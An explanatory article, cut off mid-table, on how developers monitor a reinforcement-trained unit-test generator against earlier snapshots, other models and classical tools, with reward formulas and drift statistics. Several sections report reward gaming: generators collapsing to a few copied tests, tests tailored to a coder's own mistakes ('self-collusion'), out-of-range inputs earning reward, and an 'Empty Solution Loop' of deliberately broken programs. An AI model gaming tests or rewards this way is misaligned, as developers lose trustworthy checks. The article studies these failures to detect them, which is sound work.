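# Checking a test generator in training against earlier snapshots, other models and classical test tools

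## What does a test generator do, and how can training change it?

A unit test is a small automatic check on a program. It consists of an input and an expected output, which is the result a correct program must return for that input. A computer runs the program on the input, and the program passes if its result matches the expected output. A test generator is a language model that reads the description of a programming task and writes tests for it. It often works alongside a coder, a model that writes the programs being tested.

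Developers can improve both the coder and the test generator by reinforcement learning. The model produces many answers, a scoring rule gives each one a numerical reward, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. Tests are a convenient source of reward for a coder because a computer can quickly check whether a program passes. If the tests are bad, though, the coder learns to write programs that satisfy bad tests, and its scores may still rise. Developers can look for this problem by comparing the generator during training with an older copy of the same model, a different model, or a test-writing tool that doesn't use a language model.

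### What makes a test good

Suppose a function takes a year and returns True if it is a leap year and False otherwise. In the Gregorian calendar, a year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that century years must also be divisible by 400. The input 1900 with expected output False is a good test, because every correct program passes it and a program that checks only for divisibility by 4 fails it. The input 1900 with expected output True is a wrong test, because correct programs fail it and that faulty program passes it. The input 2023 with expected output False is correct but nearly useless, since even a program that returns False for every year passes it.

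A test is sound if every correct program passes it, and discriminating if at least some wrong programs fail it. Soundness depends only on the task, while discrimination depends on which wrong programs are being tested. The 1900 test catches a program that omits the century rule, but misses one that includes that rule and omits the exception for multiples of 400. Catching the second program requires an input such as 2000.

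Checking soundness directly would require running every possible correct program. In practice, developers run a single reference solution that they trust to be correct, and reject any test whose expected output differs from that solution's output. They usually trust the solution because it has passed other tests. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs*, started from TACO, a public set of 25,433 programming-contest problems, and kept the 6,318 that had at least 50 tests and at least one submitted solution that passed them all. Even with this strict filter, a solution could have a fault that none of those tests exposes.

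### How the rewards work

The coder earns reward when its programs pass tests, and the generator earns reward when its tests separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Scoring the generator therefore requires labels for which programs are correct, before there is a trustworthy generator to supply them. Training schemes differ mostly in where they get these labels.

*Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses ready-made tests to determine which programs are correct. Its scheme, CURE, trains one model as both coder and tester and needs no reference solution. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. The training system runs every program on every generated test and on a set of ground-truth tests that came with the task, then records the passes and failures in a matrix with a row for each program and a column for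 each test. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the ground-truth tests. The coder's reward is the number of ground-truth tests its program passes, so the generated tests don't affect that reward during this training.

The reward for a generated test comes from its column in the matrix. If there are W wrong programs, then

reward = (W if every correct program passes the test, otherwise 0) − (number of wrong programs that pass it).

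A test that all the correct programs pass therefore earns one point for each wrong program it catches. A test that fails any correct program loses one point for each wrong program it lets through. Suppose that in the leap-year task the coder has written one correct program and two wrong ones, and that the ground-truth tests have labelled them properly:

| Test | Correct program | Checks only for 4 | Checks for 4 and 100, forgets 400 | CURE reward |
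|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900, expects False | pass | fail | pass | 2 − 1 = +1 |
| 2023, expects False | pass | pass | pass | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 1900, expects True | fail | pass | fail | 0 − 1 = −1 |

A simpler rule would give a test 1 point if all correct programs pass it and 0 otherwise. Under that rule the first two tests in the table earn the same, and training favours easy tests because they are easier to get right. Wang and colleagues tried the simpler rule on a model with 14 billion parameters, and it did moderately worse than the full formula. After 100 training steps, wrong programs passed correct tests 42.2% of the time under the simpler rule and still did so 36.5% of the time under the full formula. They passed wrong tests 14.7% of the time under the simpler rule and 9.1% under the full formula.

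The formula comes from a voting argument. Let many generated tests vote between a correct program and a wrong one. Write p for the probability that a test is correct, a for the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and b for the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. The correct program then gains a vote on its rival with probability p(1 − a) and loses one with probability (1 − p)b. The difference between the two is

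μ = p(1 − a) − (1 − p)b.

If μ is above zero, the correct program becomes more likely to win as the number of tests m grows, and the chance that it fails to win is at most exp(−μ²m/8). Each test's reward is an estimate of its contribution to μ. The proof assumes that the tests are independent, which is optimistic for tests from a single model that may have misread the task. The bound is also loose. With 16 tests and a μ of 0.5, it is 0.61. It is useful for identifying μ as the quantity a generator should improve.

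CURE rescales the rewards within each batch, so a test's effect on the model depends on how its reward compares with those of the other fifteen tests. In a batch full of wrong tests, a trivial test with a reward of 0 scores higher than the rest, so the model becomes more likely to generate it.

Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025), in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, give the two roles to separate models that train in turn, each against the other. Their method, UTRL, needs a reference solution for each task but no existing tests. The generator writes a set of tests, and the system discards those that the reference solution fails. The main part of the generator's reward is the share of the coder's programs that fail at least one remaining test. In their example, three of five tests remain and catch four of six programs, giving a reward of 0.667. A smaller part,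 weighted at 0.15 against 0.85 for the main part, measures validity, which is the number of valid tests divided by the number written, or by 12 if the generator wrote fewer than 12.

The coder is trained next, and its reward is the share of surviving tests that its program passes. UTRL thus feeds generated tests back into the coder's training, which neither CURE nor the scheme of Xu and colleagues does in its main loop. The resulting coder solved 15.3% of 945 contest problems at the first attempt, close to the 15.9% solved by a coder trained on the benchmark's own tests. A coder trained on tests from GPT-4o solved under 12%. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues used tests from a finished CURE generator for further reinforcement learning on an existing 14-billion-parameter model, and report gains comparable to those from labelled tests. Results like these encourage replacing human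 tests with generated ones, which is why the generator needs monitoring.

The third scheme, from Xu and colleagues, splits the generator's training into two stages. One model again plays both roles, and the generator's prompt contains a program as well as the task. In the first stage, a test gets a reward of 1 if the reference solution returns the expected output and the test is not a copy of an example in the task description. In the second stage, the wrong program in the prompt must also fail the test. These wrong programs come from a rolling store of the model's own recent attempts, so the generator practises on mistakes the coder is currently making. Training moves to the second stage once about 75% of the generated tests are sound, which took 200 steps for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 40 steps for a 7-billion-parameter model.

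The order matters because a reward for sound and discriminating tests is almost always zero for a weak generator, and a model can't learn from a reward that is always zero. When Xu and colleagues used the second-stage reward from the start, it stayed sparse for many steps. The first stage is not enough on its own either. They had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 programs per problem and used tests to pick one. Adding the model's own tests to the public ones raised the success rate from 35.83% to 36.70% after first-stage training alone, and from 36.26% to 39.40% after both stages.

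One of their examples shows what the second stage is meant to achieve. The task gives some scores from a football match in chronological order and asks for the largest possible number of moments at which the teams were level. The generator wrote a match that passes through 0:0, 2:2 and 3:3, with expected output 4. The wrong program returned 5 because it counted the draw at 2:2 twice.

### How the same rewards can lead a generator astray

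Permissive tests are the best-documented danger. Lee and colleagues added the floor of 12 tests to their validity reward because, when validity was a plain ratio of sound tests to tests written, the generator ended up writing only two or three basic tests copied from the task description. Soundness alone would have shown an improvement while the tests stopped catching anything. Training without the validity reward made tests less sound. After 50 training steps, generators trained on discrimination alone wrote sound tests 49.7% of the time, against 64.3% for those trained on validity alone and 57.2% for the 0.85 mixture. The mixture chose the best programs, but its lead over validity alone was small, at 13.8% against 13.1% with one coder and 13.7% against 12.4% with another.

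Wrong expected outputs are harder to detect when they match the coder's mistakes. CURE guards against them as long as the ground-truth tests separate right programs from wrong ones. In the leap-year example, suppose the coder has produced only the two wrong programs and the ground-truth tests cover 2000, 2023 and 2024. The program that checks only for divisibility by 4 passes all three tests and counts as correct, while the other fails on 2000 and counts as wrong. The formula then gives +1 to the incorrect test that expects True for 1900 and −1 to the correct test that expects False, so it rewards the generator for repeating the coder's error.

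How often this happens depends on the quality of the ground-truth tests. *CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing benchmark tests often miss corner cases and let incorrect solutions pass. In *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), strengthening a set of tests over four rounds reduced the share of programs that passed from 43.80% to 31.22%. If the added tests were correct, about one program in eight had wrongly passed the original tests. When one model writes both the code and the tests, it may tailor the tests to the code if it can see it, which *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls self-collusion. Tests can also copy errors from code that another model wrote.

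A reference solution closes most of this gap, because it returns False for 1900 whatever answer the coder gives. A smaller gap remains because contest problems set limits on their inputs. The rewards of Xu and colleagues and of Lee and colleagues check only that the reference solution returns the expected output, not that the input is legal. Xu and colleagues also count it as a success when the wrong program crashes or runs out of time. An input beyond the stated limits could therefore earn full reward, although a correct program that relied on those limits might fail it too. The mathematical analysis by Xu and colleagues assumes that all inputs are legal.

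A generator may also become too narrow. In the second stage of Xu and colleagues' training, a test has to defeat only the one wrong program in its prompt, so the reward does not favour tests that catch several kinds of mistake. Once the coder stops making a mistake, the generator may stop testing for it. This risk follows from the design, but the results so far do not show that it occurred. Tests from their 7-billion-parameter model were better at choosing among programs from strong outside models than those models' own tests. However, on programs from the jointly trained 1.5-billion-parameter model, that model's own tests led to a correct choice on 20.52% of TACO problems, against 18.79% for tests from a generator trained only on test writing. The jointly trained generator may have specialised in this coder's mistakes, or it may just write better tests.

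The coder's side can collapse as well. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, trained one model both to write programs and to judge them in pairs. The judge scores each program in a pair without writing tests, and its reward depends on how close the scores are to the truth. They describe an "Empty Solution Loop": if the judge trains on pairs in which both programs are wrong, the model may begin to write empty or trivially broken programs, because these are the easiest to recognise as wrong and so bring a high reward for judging. On a task the model cannot solve, writing an empty program does not lower its coding reward, since any wrong program gets zero. They addressed this by training the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

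Singh and colleagues describe the loop as a danger but don't measure it. Their set-up differs from test generation because no tests are run for the judge, but the same mechanism applies. Any reward for catching wrong programs rises when the programs get worse, so if one model writes both the programs and the tests, training can raise the reward by improving the tests or by making the programs worse.

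### Snapshots, drift and the things to compare with

The generator's own reward is therefore a poor gauge of its quality. In UTRL, the generator's discrimination reward was 0.626 at the end of its first turn of training. Lee and colleagues then trained the coder for 330 steps and left the generator unchanged. When they resumed training the generator, its reward had dropped to 0.375, because the coder had improved. A second turn raised the reward only to 0.447, yet the later generator's tests picked out better programs than the earlier one's.

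A fairer measure compares the generator with something fixed, such as a snapshot. A snapshot is a saved copy of the generator from an earlier point in training that receives no further updates. Developers can give the snapshot and the current generator the same tasks and see where their tests differ. Any change in the generator's behaviour on the same tasks is drift, whether for better or worse. Degradation is drift that makes the tests less sound or less discriminating. The two are easy to confuse because training is supposed to cause drift. In CURE, the share of correct tests from the 14-billion-parameter model rose from 27.8% to 73.3% on one benchmark, so a snapshot from the start would have disagreed with the finished generator on a large part of the tasks, and the snapshot would usually have been wrong. The collapse to two or three copied tests in UTRL was also drift, but there the earlier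 snapshot would have been the better generator.

A comparator is anything developers compare the current generator with, and each kind suits a different question. Comparing the generator with an earlier snapshot shows whether it has changed since then, and on which tasks. The snapshot will also make any mistake the model has made since before training began, so this comparison won't reveal it. To look for such mistakes, developers use a separately trained model, hoping it has different weaknesses. Classical test tools work without a language model. Some produce random inputs, while mutation testing plants small faults in a program and counts how many the tests catch. Developers can use these tools to check whether the generator's tests miss faults that any language model might overlook.

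## How can two generators be compared when they write different tests?

Suppose developers ask the current generator and a snapshot for two tests each of the leap-year function. The current generator writes 1900 (expects False) and 2023 (expects False). The snapshot writes 2000 (expects True) and 2023 (expects False). All four tests are sound, but the two suites share only one input. On a contest problem whose input is a list of a thousand numbers, the suites would usually share none, so a line-by-line comparison would show differences almost everywhere, even between two equally good generators. Developers need a common basis for comparison, which can be the inputs, the programs being judged, or summary statistics of the tests.

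### Three ways to compare test suites

Developers compare two generators on the same inputs by pooling the inputs from both test suites for a task, removing duplicates, and having each generator predict the expected output for every input. Each generator gets the task description but not the other's predictions. The disagreement rate is the share of pooled inputs on which the predictions differ. In the leap-year example, the pool is 1900, 2000 and 2023. If both generators predict False, True and False, the rate is zero.

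Developers need to treat answers such as 2 and 2.0 as equal and leave out tasks that allow several right answers. They should also give every task the same weight, or tasks with many tests will dominate the disagreement rate. Reporting disagreement separately for the inputs each generator chose helps, because a generator may be choosing only inputs that are easy for it.

This procedure measures how well a generator works out expected outputs, not how well it chooses inputs. A generator that has collapsed into copying two or three examples from the task description could still give the correct output for every pooled input. Its answer for a given input may also differ from the one it would have put in its own test, because writing a whole test is a slightly different task.

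In the second procedure, developers collect a fixed pool of correct and wrong programs for each task and run both suites on every program. A suite accepts a program that passes all of its tests and rejects any other. The developers then count the programs that one suite accepts and the other rejects.

| Program in the pool | Current generator's suite | Snapshot's suite |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | accept | accept |
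| Checks only for 4 | reject | accept |
| Checks for 4 and 100, forgets 400 | accept | reject |

The suites disagree on two of the three programs, although the pooled inputs showed no disagreement. Each suite catches one of the two wrong programs, so comparing totals would show no difference either. Developers have to compare the verdicts program by program.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing deployed language-model systems, defines behavioural drift between versions t and t+1 in the same way:

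D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)],

where g_t(x) is the outcome version t chooses for request x. For test suites, x is a program and the outcome is accept or reject. *RADE* treats a nonzero D as a list of cases to inspect and not as a failure. It also warns that D misses changes in content that leave the type of outcome the same. A suite may reject a wrong program because a good test catches its bug, or because a bad test has the wrong expected output, and the verdict is the same. Including several correct programs in the pool helps, because a wrong expected output will usually reject those too.

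The verdicts also depend on which mistakes the pool contains. If no program in it omits the rule about 400, the generator can stop testing that rule without changing any verdict. Developers could replace the pool with the coder's latest programs, but then a change in the verdicts might come from the coder, as the falling reward in UTRL did. *RADE* recommends testing each update on both a persistent set of cases and a fresh one. For a test generator, that would mean using one fixed pool and another of recent programs, with separate results for each.

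The third procedure compares distributions: the number of tests per task, the size of the inputs, the share of edge cases (inputs at the limits of what the task allows, such as an empty list), and the share of tests that execute without an error. It needs no reference solution or pool of programs, so developers can run it at every training step. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a paper on auditing the brands that language models recommend, describes two statistics that have become standard in commercial monitoring tools. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test suits quantities on a scale. It finds the largest gap between the cumulative shares of the two samples. If the snapshot writes fewer than ten tests on 10% of tasks and the current generator does so on 80%, the gap is at least 70 percentage points. The Population Stability Index suits categories. It sums (p − q) × ln(p/q) over them, where p and q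 are a category's shares in the two samples. If edge cases fall from 30% to 15% of inputs, the index is 0.15 × ln 2 − 0.15 × ln(0.70/0.85), or about 0.13. The index is the same if they rise from 15% to 30%, so developers have to look at the shares to see the direction.

Comparing distributions would have immediately exposed the collapse to two or three copied tests in UTRL, but it doesn't measure correctness. A suite whose expected outputs are all wrong can match a perfect one in number of tests, input sizes and share of edge cases.

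### The noise floor

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a snapshot writes different tests each time it gets the same task. Reducing the randomness doesn't fully prevent this. *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024) had GPT-3.5-turbo write tests five times with settings that should make it always pick the most likely next word. Every pair of runs scored above 85.3% on CodeBLEU, a measure of similarity between pieces of code, but none reached 100%.

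Generated programs can also vary when the request stays the same. Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*, sent ChatGPT the same request several times at its default settings. The resulting programs had no test output in common on 75.76% of the tasks in one contest dataset, and on 51.00% and 47.56% of the tasks in two other datasets.

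These models are old, but newer ones also vary between runs, even when their average success rate is stable. In *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid tests was the same in all three runs for only 33 of the requirements, and even for those the tests themselves could differ.

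Before comparing the current generator with a snapshot, developers need to know how often two samples from the snapshot disagree. They sample it twice on the same tasks and run both samples through the comparison procedure. The resulting disagreement rate is the noise floor. It differs between procedures, because an expected output may stay the same across samples while a suite's verdict changes if one sample includes a bad test.

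In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) begins measuring changes in a model's behaviour with a similar check, which he calls a null test. He cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which outputs from the same version disagreed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. Kaplan's instrument measures the difference between two average scores. This should be close to zero for two samples from one model because random variation cancels out in the averages, whereas every disagreement adds to the count.

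Now suppose a snapshot disagrees with itself on 7% of pooled inputs, and the current generator disagrees with the snapshot on 12%. It is tempting to subtract and conclude that training changed the generator's answers on 5% of inputs. To see why this can be wrong, imagine that the snapshot has a settled answer on 86% of inputs and chooses between two answers by a coin toss on the other 14%. Two coin tosses differ half the time, which gives the 7%. At least three different changes would then produce the 12%:

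| What training did | Current generator's disagreement with itself | Disagreement with the snapshot | Inputs on which behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed the answer on 5% of inputs, all of them settled before | 7% | 12% | 5% |
| Turned 10% of inputs from settled answers into coin tosses | 12% | 12% | 10% |
| Settled all the coin tosses and reversed the answer on another 5% of inputs, all of them settled before | 0% | 12% | 19% |

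Subtracting the noise floor gives the right answer only in the first row. In a fourth case, training makes the generator consistent on every input where its result had been a coin toss, and changes nothing else. The generator then behaves differently on 14% of inputs, but its disagreement with the snapshot is 7%, the same as the noise floor.

The missing number is the current generator's disagreement with itself, so developers have to sample it twice as well. They can then calculate

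excess = (disagreement between the two) − ½ × (snapshot's disagreement with itself + current generator's disagreement with itself).

This gives 5, 2.5 and 8.5 percentage points for the three rows, and 3.5 for the fourth case. If the rates are exact, the excess is zero only when both models give every answer with the same probability on every input. It measures the size of the change, not the number of inputs affected. A complete reversal counts fully, while a change between always giving one answer and splitting evenly between that answer and another counts a quarter as much.

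The rates are also estimates. With 500 inputs, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 1.5 points for the 12% rate and about 1.1 points for the 7% rate. If the two errors are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point difference runs from about 1.4 to 8.6 points.

Kaplan also checks whether his instrument detects real drift. He fine-tunes models on medical advice, a chosen share of which is subtly harmful, and measures how large that share must be before the instrument registers a change. Developers of a test generator could similarly corrupt the expected outputs in, say, 5% of a snapshot's tests and see whether their comparison detects the difference. If it doesn't, a report of "no change" is weak evidence that the generator stayed the same.

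Two of his other findings probably apply here too. Most of the noise came from the models and not from the AI judge that scored them, so adding questions improved precision more than a better judge would have. The drift was also concentrated in a few kinds of behaviour, so an overall score would have missed it. A test generator might get worse only on graph problems, and breaking down the results by type of task would help detect that.

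### Pairing and resampling by task

Some tasks are hard for every generator. If the snapshot and the current generator get different tasks, part of the difference between their scores comes from the tasks. Giving both the same tasks removes this part, because developers can calculate a difference for each task and then average the differences. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) applied this paired design to language models. As *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out the formula, the standard error of the average difference is

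SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ),

where dᵢ is the difference on task i, d̄ is the average difference and n is the number of tasks.

Pairing, or running both generators on the same tasks, makes the comparison more precise whenever they tend to do poorly on the same tasks. Suppose the share of sound tests varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points for both generators, and the shares have a correlation of 0.8. With 200 tasks per generator, the standard error of the difference is 3.0 points if the generators get different tasks and 1.3 points if they share them. A real change of 3 points is one standard error in the first design and more than two in the second, so only the second is likely to detect it.

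The number of tasks matters more than the number of tests, because a generator that misreads one task may get the expected output wrong in every test it writes for that task. Suppose it writes 12 tests for each of 200 tasks and 60% of the tests are sound. Treating the 2,400 tests as independent gives a standard error of 1.0 point. If the correlation between two tests for the same task is 0.5, the true standard error is √(1 + 11 × 0.5), or about 2.5, times as large. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing model evaluations, corrects for this correlation. Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

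Resampling by task deals with the problem without a formula. Developers draw 200 tasks at random from the 200, allowing repeats, and take all the tests both generators wrote for each task drawn. They calculate the difference between the generators on this new set, repeat the procedure thousands of times, and use the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Kaplan does the same with questions, writing six paraphrases of each question and always resampling it together with all six.

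Resampling tasks doesn't account for randomness in training, since another run from a different random seed might have drifted differently. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different group from the Singh and colleagues behind *V1*, studied a way of choosing training prompts for a small model that solves maths problems. It raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points in each of three studies, and the intervals over training runs excluded zero. When they also resampled the 200 test problems, all three intervals included zero. The gain held up only when they scored the last set of runs on 1,543 further problems. A developer who watches a single generator on a few hundred tasks should expect similar uncertainty about small changes.

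### Checking again and again

Developers who monitor training check the generator many times. A statistical test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of checks when nothing has changed. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real checks are not fully independent, because they often reuse the same snapshot and successive versions of the generator resemble each other. This usually lowers the chance, but it can remain far above 5%.

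The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold for each check. With 20 checks, dividing 5% by 20 gives a threshold of 0.25%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% whether or not the checks are independent. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/20, the next with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. *evalci* applies a correction across every comparison it runs, including those a user might want to leave out of the report. This matters because even three procedures, two snapshots and 20 checks make 120 statistical tests.

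A stricter threshold judges each check on its own, so it tends to miss a small shift that persists. A cumulative-sum chart, which goes back to work by Page in 1954, adds up the evidence over time. At each check, developers calculate how far the disagreement rate lies above its usual level, in standard deviations. Calling this z, they update a running total:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k).

The allowance k keeps ordinary noise from building up in S, and the chart raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a lasting rise of one standard deviation in the rate increases S by about 0.5 per check, so the alarm comes after roughly ten checks. With the corrected threshold of 0.25%, a single check has to lie 2.8 standard deviations above the usual level to raise an alarm. After the same shift, fewer than 4% of checks do, and the chance of catching the shift within ten checks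 is only about 30%. Raising h reduces false alarms but delays true ones, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this trade-off as central to monitoring.

The more checks are run, the stricter the threshold should be. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 commercial model services every hour for more than four months, or roughly half a million checks. A 5% significance level would produce about 25,000 false alarms over that many checks. The paper reported a change only when its statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average, and it found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the services. The statistic compared neighbouring stretches of time, which suits sudden changes. Training changes a generator gradually, so comparing neighbouring checkpoints could miss a slow decline.

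Comparing with an older snapshot avoids that problem, but ordinary learning will raise the disagreement rate and set off the chart (how fast depends on the choice of snapshot). *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) offers a statistical test in which users set a tolerance for differences in behaviour, and the test checks for evidence of a larger difference. It remains valid however often they look at the data, so they don't have to decide the number of checks in advance. The tolerance is hard to set for a test generator, because a harmless change in the style of the tests may be larger than a harmful change in their expected outputs.

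### Do the two models sample from the same distribution?

A more general statistical test can check whether a model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares a set of texts from one model with a set from another and tests whether both could come from the same distribution. The method is meant for customers who want to know whether a company is serving the model it advertises.

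The test starts from a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two texts. Gao and colleagues calculate the average similarity within each set and between the sets, and combine them into a distance called the Maximum Mean Discrepancy:

MMD = (average within set 1) + (average within set 2) − 2 × (average between sets).

If the models are the same, texts from different sets are about as similar as texts from the same set, and the distance between the sets is close to zero. To judge whether a distance is large, evaluators can shuffle the texts between the two sets many times, recalculate the distance each time, and count how often chance produces one at least as large.

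The simplest kernel gives 1 to identical texts and 0 to all others. With this kernel and one answer per input, the MMD averaged over inputs is exactly twice the excess calculated for the noise floor. Long texts are almost never identical, so Gao and colleagues prefer a kernel that counts the positions at which two texts have the same token (a word or part of one). With 25 prompts and an average of ten samples per prompt, a test using this kernel detected quantised models (copies that store their numbers less precisely) and watermarked ones with a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4%. The test was much weaker against the mildest form of quantisation they tried.

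The test is very sensitive to training. It detected the change in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model more than half the time after one pass over 1,000 fine-tuning samples, which took just 42 training steps at a low learning rate. This held even when the fine-tuning data was code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. Comparisons between different models had a power of 100%, except for some pairs within the Llama family, where it was about 75%.

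This sensitivity limits the method's value for watching a generator in training. The generator is supposed to change, so its distribution is expected to differ from the snapshot's. The size of the distance is a little more informative. Gao and colleagues compared it with accuracy on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, and found only a moderate link (R² = 0.392). Some pairs of models were far apart but about equally accurate, often because both were nearly always wrong in different ways. The method is more useful for checking things that should stay the same, such as whether a snapshot reloaded after a software update still produces the same distribution.

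Developers can use a more detailed method if they have access to the snapshot's internal probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes a rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues that, for each prompt, draws one text from the model under examination and about a hundred from a reference model. It then ranks the first text among the others by the probability the reference model gives it. If the two models are the same, the ranks will be spread roughly evenly over many prompts. With a snapshot as the reference, ranks clustered at the low-probability end would show that the current generator favours tests the snapshot was unlikely to write. Those tests may be better or worse.

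### Scoring the same outputs twice

Developers can also check a generator without a second one, by scoring the same outputs with a lenient scorer and a strict one and watching the gap between the two scores. Singh, Chen and colleagues did this while training language models to solve maths problems by reinforcement learning. Their instructions asked for the final answer in a box. The lenient scorer, which supplied the reward by default, read the boxed answer or, if there was none, the last number in the text. The strict scorer accepted only boxed answers. The researchers counted an evaluation as drifted when lenient accuracy exceeded strict accuracy by more than 0.1. With eight solutions to each of 200 problems, this meant that more than 160 of the 1,600 solutions were right only under the lenient rule.

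Drift was most common with a 0.6-billion-parameter model at twice the usual learning rate, where 49 of 408 evaluations drifted. At the usual rate, one evaluation in the same set of runs drifted. They found no drift in other studies, for example in 306 evaluations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When they retrained the drifting set-ups with the strict scorer as the reward, none of 2,196 evaluations drifted, and accuracy on the lenient scorer did not fall.

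Doubling the learning rate raised the 0.6-billion-parameter model's lenient accuracy by 2.7 points but lowered its strict accuracy from 41.0% to 36.6%. Developers who looked only at lenient accuracy, which served as the reward, would have seen an improvement.

Singh, Chen and colleagues measured maths answers, but their design also works well for tests. Both scorers grade the same outputs, so the gap between their scores contains no noise from sampling the generator twice, though it still varies with the choice of tasks. A natural pair for a test generator would be a lenient scorer that accepts a test if the reference solution returns the expected output, and a strict one that also requires a legal input. If the reward ignores legality, a growing gap would show that the generator was learning to exploit this. Another pair could differ in how strictly a test must follow the required format.

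These numbers don't transfer to test generators. The threshold of 0.1 was chosen for one kind of output, and a generator whose illegal inputs rose from 0% to 9% would stay below it. The drift in the maths experiments was a change in formatting, and there is no evidence yet on how often test generators develop a similar gap. The check also misses any fault that both scorers accept. For example, if the reference solution is wrong about the year 1900, a test that expects True passes both the lenient and the strict scorer, and the gap stays at zero.

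## Does disagreement mean the generator has got worse or better?

Suppose each pooled input has a single correct output, and the current generator and a snapshot give different expected outputs on 12% of the inputs, well above the noise floor. Training has changed the generator, but the 12% doesn't show which of the two has the lower error rate, meaning the share of inputs it gets wrong.

### What the disagreement rate shows on its own

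Write e_old for the snapshot's error rate, e_new for the current generator's and d for the disagreement rate. If the current generator is wrong on a case, then either the snapshot is wrong too or the two disagree, so e_new can't exceed e_old + d. The same reasoning with the roles swapped shows that e_old can't exceed e_new + d. And if the two disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so d can't exceed e_old + e_new. Together these give

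|d − e_old| ≤ e_new ≤ e_old + d.

If the snapshot is wrong on 10% of cases and the disagreement rate is 12%, the current generator's error rate is between 2% and 22%. It is 2% if the generator has corrected all the snapshot's errors and made new ones on 2% of cases, and 22% if it has kept all the old errors and got another 12% of cases wrong. A 12% disagreement rate is therefore consistent with the generator making anywhere from a fifth as many errors as the snapshot to more than twice as many.

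In an example from *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, Calmon and colleagues, 2024), two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on anywhere from 1% to 19% of cases.

The disagreement rate d can't prove that the generator has improved, because the upper limit on its error rate, e_old + d, is never below the snapshot's error rate, e_old. It can prove that the generator has got worse if d is more than twice e_old, because the lower limit, d − e_old, is then above e_old. For example, if the snapshot is wrong on 10% of cases and the two disagree on 25%, the current generator must be wrong on at least 15%. This works only if the snapshot's error rate is below 50%, since d can't exceed 100%. A snapshot of the CURE generator from before training, with about 72% of its tests wrong, therefore can't be used to detect degradation this way.

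### Disagreement within one model

The rule that at least one side of a disagreement is wrong also applies to two answers from the same model. Both answers have the same error rate, so the model disagrees with itself at most twice as often as it is wrong. A generator's error rate is therefore at least half its noise floor. For example, a snapshot that disagrees with itself on 7% of cases has an error rate of at least 3.5%.

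Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) proved this inequality for generated programs in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* and measured how useful it is. They had each of 16 models write ten programs for every task in two sets of short Python problems, MBPP (426 tasks) and HumanEval (164 tasks). They altered the benchmarks' test inputs to get 1,000 inputs per task and ran randomly chosen pairs of a model's programs on them. Incoherence is the share of inputs on which the two programs return different results. They measured the error by comparing the programs with a reference solution.

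| | Error | Incoherence | Faulty tasks with some incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, average of 16 models | 30.1% | 12.0% | 69% |
| HumanEval, average of 16 models | 10.5% | 5.6% | 66% |
| HumanEval, Llama with 8 billion parameters | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% |
| HumanEval, Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 30% |

The bound, half of the incoherence, is valid but low. On MBPP it is 6.0%, a fifth of the true error. Checking for any incoherence works better, and flagged about two-thirds of the tasks on which a model made errors. On HumanEval the method did worst with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were usually consistent even when they were wrong. Among tasks with no incoherence, the average error was still 18.7% on MBPP and 4.7% on HumanEval.

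Incoherence also depends on how random the model's choices are. When Valentin and colleagues raised GPT-4o's temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0.2 to 1.0, the share of faulty MBPP tasks they detected rose from 54% to 81%. So if training makes a test generator more consistent, its incoherence will fall whether or not it makes fewer errors.

Valentin and colleagues also ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with no incoherence. This ranking closely matched the ranking by the share of tasks with no error, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94. However, those models differ widely, and successive snapshots of one generator may be too similar for such a ranking to separate them. The experiments covered programs rather than tests, but the proof also applies to the expected outputs in tests because it assumes only that each input has one correct result.

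### Measuring the change from the disagreements alone

Developers can measure the change in the error rate exactly if they find out which side is right in each disagreement. Suppose the pool has 1,000 cases, and the two generators disagree on 120 of them:

| | Cases |
|---|---|
| Current generator right, snapshot wrong | 80 |
| Current generator wrong, snapshot right | 30 |
| Both wrong, with different answers | 10 |
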